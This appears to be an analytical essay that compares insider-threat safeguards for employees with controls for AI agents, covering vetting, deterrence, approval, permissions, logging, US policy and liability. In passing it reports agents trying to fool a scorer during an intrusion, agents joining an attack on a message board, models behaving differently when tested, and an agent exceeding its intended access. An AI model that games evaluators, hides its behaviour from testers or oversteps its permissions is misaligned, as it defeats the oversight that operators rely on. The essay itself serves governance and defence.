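Access restrictions, such as a locked folder, block an agent as well as they block a human insider, whatever their intentions. Safeguards that reduce the motivation to cause harm are less certain to work on agents, because they depend on the insider caring about the consequences.

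The NPSA's three conditions describe deliberate harm, but people and agents can also cause harm by mistake, without any motive. The sales manager's agent sent the salary spreadsheet because it could search the drive and the folder was open. But the safeguards that discourage malice also make people careful. A clerk who would be embarrassed to send a client the wrong file will often check the attachment first, and an agent doesn't have that reason to check.

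The safety argument for the fictional RobotCorp covers an AI coding agent's capability and opportunity but says little about its motivation. It assumes that the agent has the wrong goals and relies on controls to catch the resulting behavior. This is sensible for software whose motives nobody can verify, but an employer who openly assumed the same of all its staff would have trouble hiring.

### Vetting before access

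Before filling a sensitive job, an employer may check an applicant's identity, criminal record, work history and debts. Martin and Mercer find that none of these checks applies directly to an AI system, but they suggest rough equivalents. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. In place of criminal records, a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep a register of models' wrongdoing. However, developers write the model cards for their own models, just as applicants write their own CVs. Martin and Mercer advise caution about safety claims that nobody has independently verified, because AI companies fund much of the research.

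Vetting an agent has one large advantage, which is that the employer can have it do the job thousands of times before giving it any real access. Suppose a firm wants to be 95% confident that an agent errs no more often than the clerk imagined earlier, who sends something confidential to the wrong person once in 10,000 messages. If the agent makes no such mistake in n test messages, the firm needs n to be large enough that

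(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05

which works out at about 30,000 messages. At 50 messages a day, the clerk would need 600 working days to complete the same trial. Many copies of the agent could finish it in an afternoon.

The result covers only messages like those in the test. If no test includes a forgotten pay committee's folder, 30,000 clean runs don't show what the agent would do with one. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as people do in interviews. The result also applies to only one version of the model. Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades can bring new risks if they are checked less carefully than the original. The firm would have to repeat the trial after every update, which is tedious but possible.

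Vetting people has a similar weakness. Most known human insiders became harmful only after joining, according to Martin and Mercer, so a clean record at hiring is weak evidence of how someone will behave years later. The US government now vets cleared staff continuously, under a programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to keep checking the reliability of models too, not just when they buy them. An employer that does this can learn more about an agent's habits than it could about a job applicant's.

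### Punishment and disapproval

Fear of punishment is much harder to apply to agents. Suppose an employee could sell a file for $20,000 but expects a 10% chance of being caught and losing $500,000 in earnings and legal costs. The expected penalty is $50,000, so the theft is not worth the risk even for someone with no scruples. An agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, calls agents "interns with root access" (unrestricted control of a computer) "and no fear of HR" in Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*

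Deterrence can still work on the people behind an agent. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become known. An employee who steals with an agent's help also has a career to lose. But if he thinks he can blame the agent and puts his chance of getting caught at 2% as a result, the expected penalty drops to $10,000 and the theft looks worthwhile. To deter him, the firm must be able to show who instructed the agent.

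Agents can respond to the prospect of a penalty, but not always in the way an employer would want. In the Hugging Face intrusion, hundreds of agents tried to fool a scorer that they expected to reject answers obtained the wrong way, whereas a cautious employee might have abandoned the task.

Deterrence does not necessarily work well on people. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security training company Hoxhunt, who thinks that fear-based monitoring and yearly compliance training have failed to change employees' behaviour. Aalto sells an alternative, but the survey evidence that people cause more incidents through carelessness than malice supports his view, because a threat of prosecution does little to deter someone who doesn't notice that they are breaking a rule.

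Colleagues' disapproval restrains agents even less. Martin and Mercer note that people depend on their relationships for their wellbeing and even their survival, while current AI systems do not. On the agents' message board, the presence of other agents seems to have made matters worse, since some joined the attack partly because others had. A developer can train a model to refuse invitations to join an attack, and a firm can instruct its agents to report them. These measures might change what an agent does, but it would still have nothing to lose from its colleagues' disapproval.

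Reporting suspicious behaviour carries over better. Many organisations have confidential channels for raising concerns about colleagues, and staff can use them to report agents too. They might do so more readily, because nobody's livelihood is at risk. Knowing what to report is harder. Security staff still struggle to find reliable early signs of trouble in people, and Martin and Mercer expect the signs to be harder to recognise in AI.

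### Sign-off by a second person

Requiring a second person's approval limits an agent's opportunity to do harm whether or not the agent fears the consequences, but agents can produce far more work than people have time to approve. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports two US officials' differing views on human oversight. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies facing cutbacks could keep someone involved at every step.

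One compromise is to require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, including 20 payments or deletions. Reviewing every action for one minute would take more than 33 hours a day, while reviewing only those 20 for five minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes. Surace similarly proposes letting agents do routine work alone but requiring an authenticated person to approve anything irreversible or high-consequence.

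This works only if the firm knows in advance which actions matter. A rule covering payments and deletions would not have stopped the agent from sending the salary spreadsheet, because it did so in an ordinary reply to a client. If the rule had also covered every email with an attachment, the manager might have caught the mistake, or she might have approved the email without checking it because it was her fortieth approval of the morning.

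The RobotCorp safety argument originally assumed that human oversight would work as well on AI as on people. The team withdrew this assumption because no evidence supported it and AI systems differ from people in speed and volume of output. Human approval may still be useful, but an approval process with a good record on employees still needs testing on agents.

Another agent could do the approving, but a second copy of the same model is a weak independent check. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's work, although even those models share some errors.

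### Permissions, records and removal

Narrow permissions are the employee safeguard that transfers best to agents. A sales manager who had to request each client's folder separately would soon complain, and her employer would probably relax the rule. An agent can make the same request hundreds of times a day without objecting. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, John Sahlin of the technology contractor GDIT argues for "zero persistent anything", meaning temporary permissions for specific tasks and no standing access. Under that rule, the manager's agent would have had access to the client's folder for a few minutes and no access to the pay committee's folder.

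Firms do not necessarily use this advantage. Setting up an agent under an employee's own account is quicker, though Rojas said that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. Keeping access narrow also takes ongoing work. Spending three minutes deciding what access each of 200 daily tasks required would take ten hours a day, so the firm has to write general rules, which tend to be loose. Martin and Mercer add that no access control system is completely secure, for people or for AI.

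Employers can also record an agent's work more fully than an employee's, because the agent works through software that can log every step. But FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency that found 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into agents' activity.

A log is also less useful if it cannot distinguish the agent from its owner. When the manager and her agent share an account, both appear under her name, and a thief who wants to blame the agent has a ready excuse. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate recommends giving each agent an identity of its own and keeping an audit trail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on governing agents in February 2026, covering identity and authorisation, according to IT Brew's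 *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

The log may include the agent's written reasoning, which employers don't have for their staff. Martin and Mercer warn against reading this reasoning as a literal account of how a model reached its conclusion, but they point out that people's explanations of their own decisions are unreliable too. For both people and agents, actions are better evidence than stated reasons, and a log can record everything an agent did.

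Removing access from an agent should be easier than dismissing an employee, who remembers what they learned and may hold a grievance. A firm can cancel an agent's credentials in moments, provided it knows which ones the agent uses. But Pillai says many organisations cannot disable a compromised agent quickly. In Rob Juncker's story, an agent kept running with nobody in charge of it after its owner left the company, because of an ordinary lapse in closing accounts.

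But switching off an agent may not remove the cause of the problem, since a new agent running on the same model with the same instructions will probably repeat the mistake. It also leaves the agent's earlier work in place. RobotCorp plans to be able to take its coding agent down, but its safety argument lists code already in shipped products as a challenge to that plan. A dismissed engineer's code also remains in products, though an agent may have written much more of it.

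### The gap in American policy

American agencies have long experience with most of these safeguards, but they designed them for people. Pistillo and colleagues found that most official frameworks define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". An insider programme monitors, investigates and disqualifies the people it covers. If its definition leaves out agents, it may be nobody's job to decide whether an agent should keep its access after an incident. Pistillo and colleagues want a programme for AI models that lists the behaviours that disqualify a model and sets out how to contain it, revoke its authority and review the case.

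Since their memo appeared in June 2026, CISA has revised its main guide to insider threats for the first time in six years. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* dates the revision to 9 September and lists AI among its new subjects. However, SecureWorld reports that the AI material covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees, not agents that are themselves insiders. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026) lists working directly with individuals who may be moving towards harmful behaviour among the guide's features of a good programme. A manager can do that with a colleague who seems angry or in debt, but it is unclear what it would mean for an agent.

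CISA had some reason to draw the line there, because the guide is for security and human resources staff, and the joint guidance of May 2026 had already told organisations to manage agents as IT systems. The risk is that human resources leaves agents to the IT department, which checks that their permissions are valid but not whether their behaviour makes sense. Rex Booth of the identity security company SailPoint told SecureWorld that the category of insiders now includes AI agents.

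A larger change came on 16 October, when NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls this the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of such agents, although the May guidance had already begun to do so. The agencies also define a new category, the "SI control incident" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), in which the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. The category covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits.

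That is close to an unsanctioned action, which also doesn't require malice. The agencies also define a near-miss, which lets organisations learn from events that might have become incidents. They recommend giving agents the least access they need, running drills, using independent auditors, and starting or resuming work only when leadership is satisfied. They also advise organisations to design controls assuming that agents will often find any weakness, which few employers have to assume about their staff.

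The definition is narrower in one respect than insider policy, which covers an employee whom an outsider tricks into sending a file. If an outsider manipulates an agent into sending the same file, the agencies do not count it as a control incident, because they regard the action as instructed. It may still be a cybersecurity incident that needs a response, but an organisation that counted only control incidents would miss one of the main ways agents can leak information.

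The salary spreadsheet is a doubtful case because nobody told the agent to send it, but answering the client was its job. The practices are also meant mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. An ordinary firm can borrow from them, but no American insider policy was written with its office agents in mind.

### Who answers for an agent

Responsibility has to fall on people or companies because nobody can usefully punish an agent. The Integrity Institute worries that calling an AI system's output "judgement" hides that responsibility. The word makes a bad outcome sound like the system's decision, when it is more accurate to say that a company built, trained and deployed a system that produced it. The danger grows when agents act before anyone reviews their reasoning, in situations the developer will never see.

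The law has begun to reject the argument that an AI acted by itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The case was a small claim about a chatbot's advice, and the decision does not bind other courts. California has gone further by passing a statute. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil case in the state by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

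Neither of these settles how to divide responsibility among the operator, the developer and the employee who was supervising the agent. California still lets each of them argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was more to blame. A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a runaway barge, offers one way to think about their shares. It treats someone as negligent if they fail to take a precaution for which

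cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

Suppose an agent handling a manager's mail has a 5% chance this year of a spill that costs $50,000, for an expected loss of $2,500. The firm could review the manager's old permissions for $500, which is less than the expected loss, so it should. Reading all 5,000 of the agent's outgoing messages would take the manager a minute each, or about $4,170 of her time at $50 an hour, so she isn't negligent if she doesn't. She might still be at fault for skipping something cheaper, such as telling the agent which folders to use. If the developer could prevent the same spill at 10,000 firms with $1 million of extra testing, it should do that too, because the cost would be only $100 a firm.

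The calculation assumes that each precaution would prevent the spill by itself. Once the firm has closed the old folder, the developer's testing prevents less harm. Courts also rarely have figures this clear. Still, the calculation shows why blaming whoever was supervising the agent will often be unfair, since that person may have had the fewest practical ways to prevent the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defective model without proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for lost data that they used professionally. A company whose agent deleted its customer database would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on other law.

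Criminal law leaves a wider gap, because offences such as theft and computer misuse generally require intent. An employee who copies a customer list to sell it can go to prison. A manager who tells an agent to copy the list is as guilty as if he had copied it himself. But if the agent copies the list and nobody intended it to, there may be no one to convict, though the firm may still have to compensate its customers.
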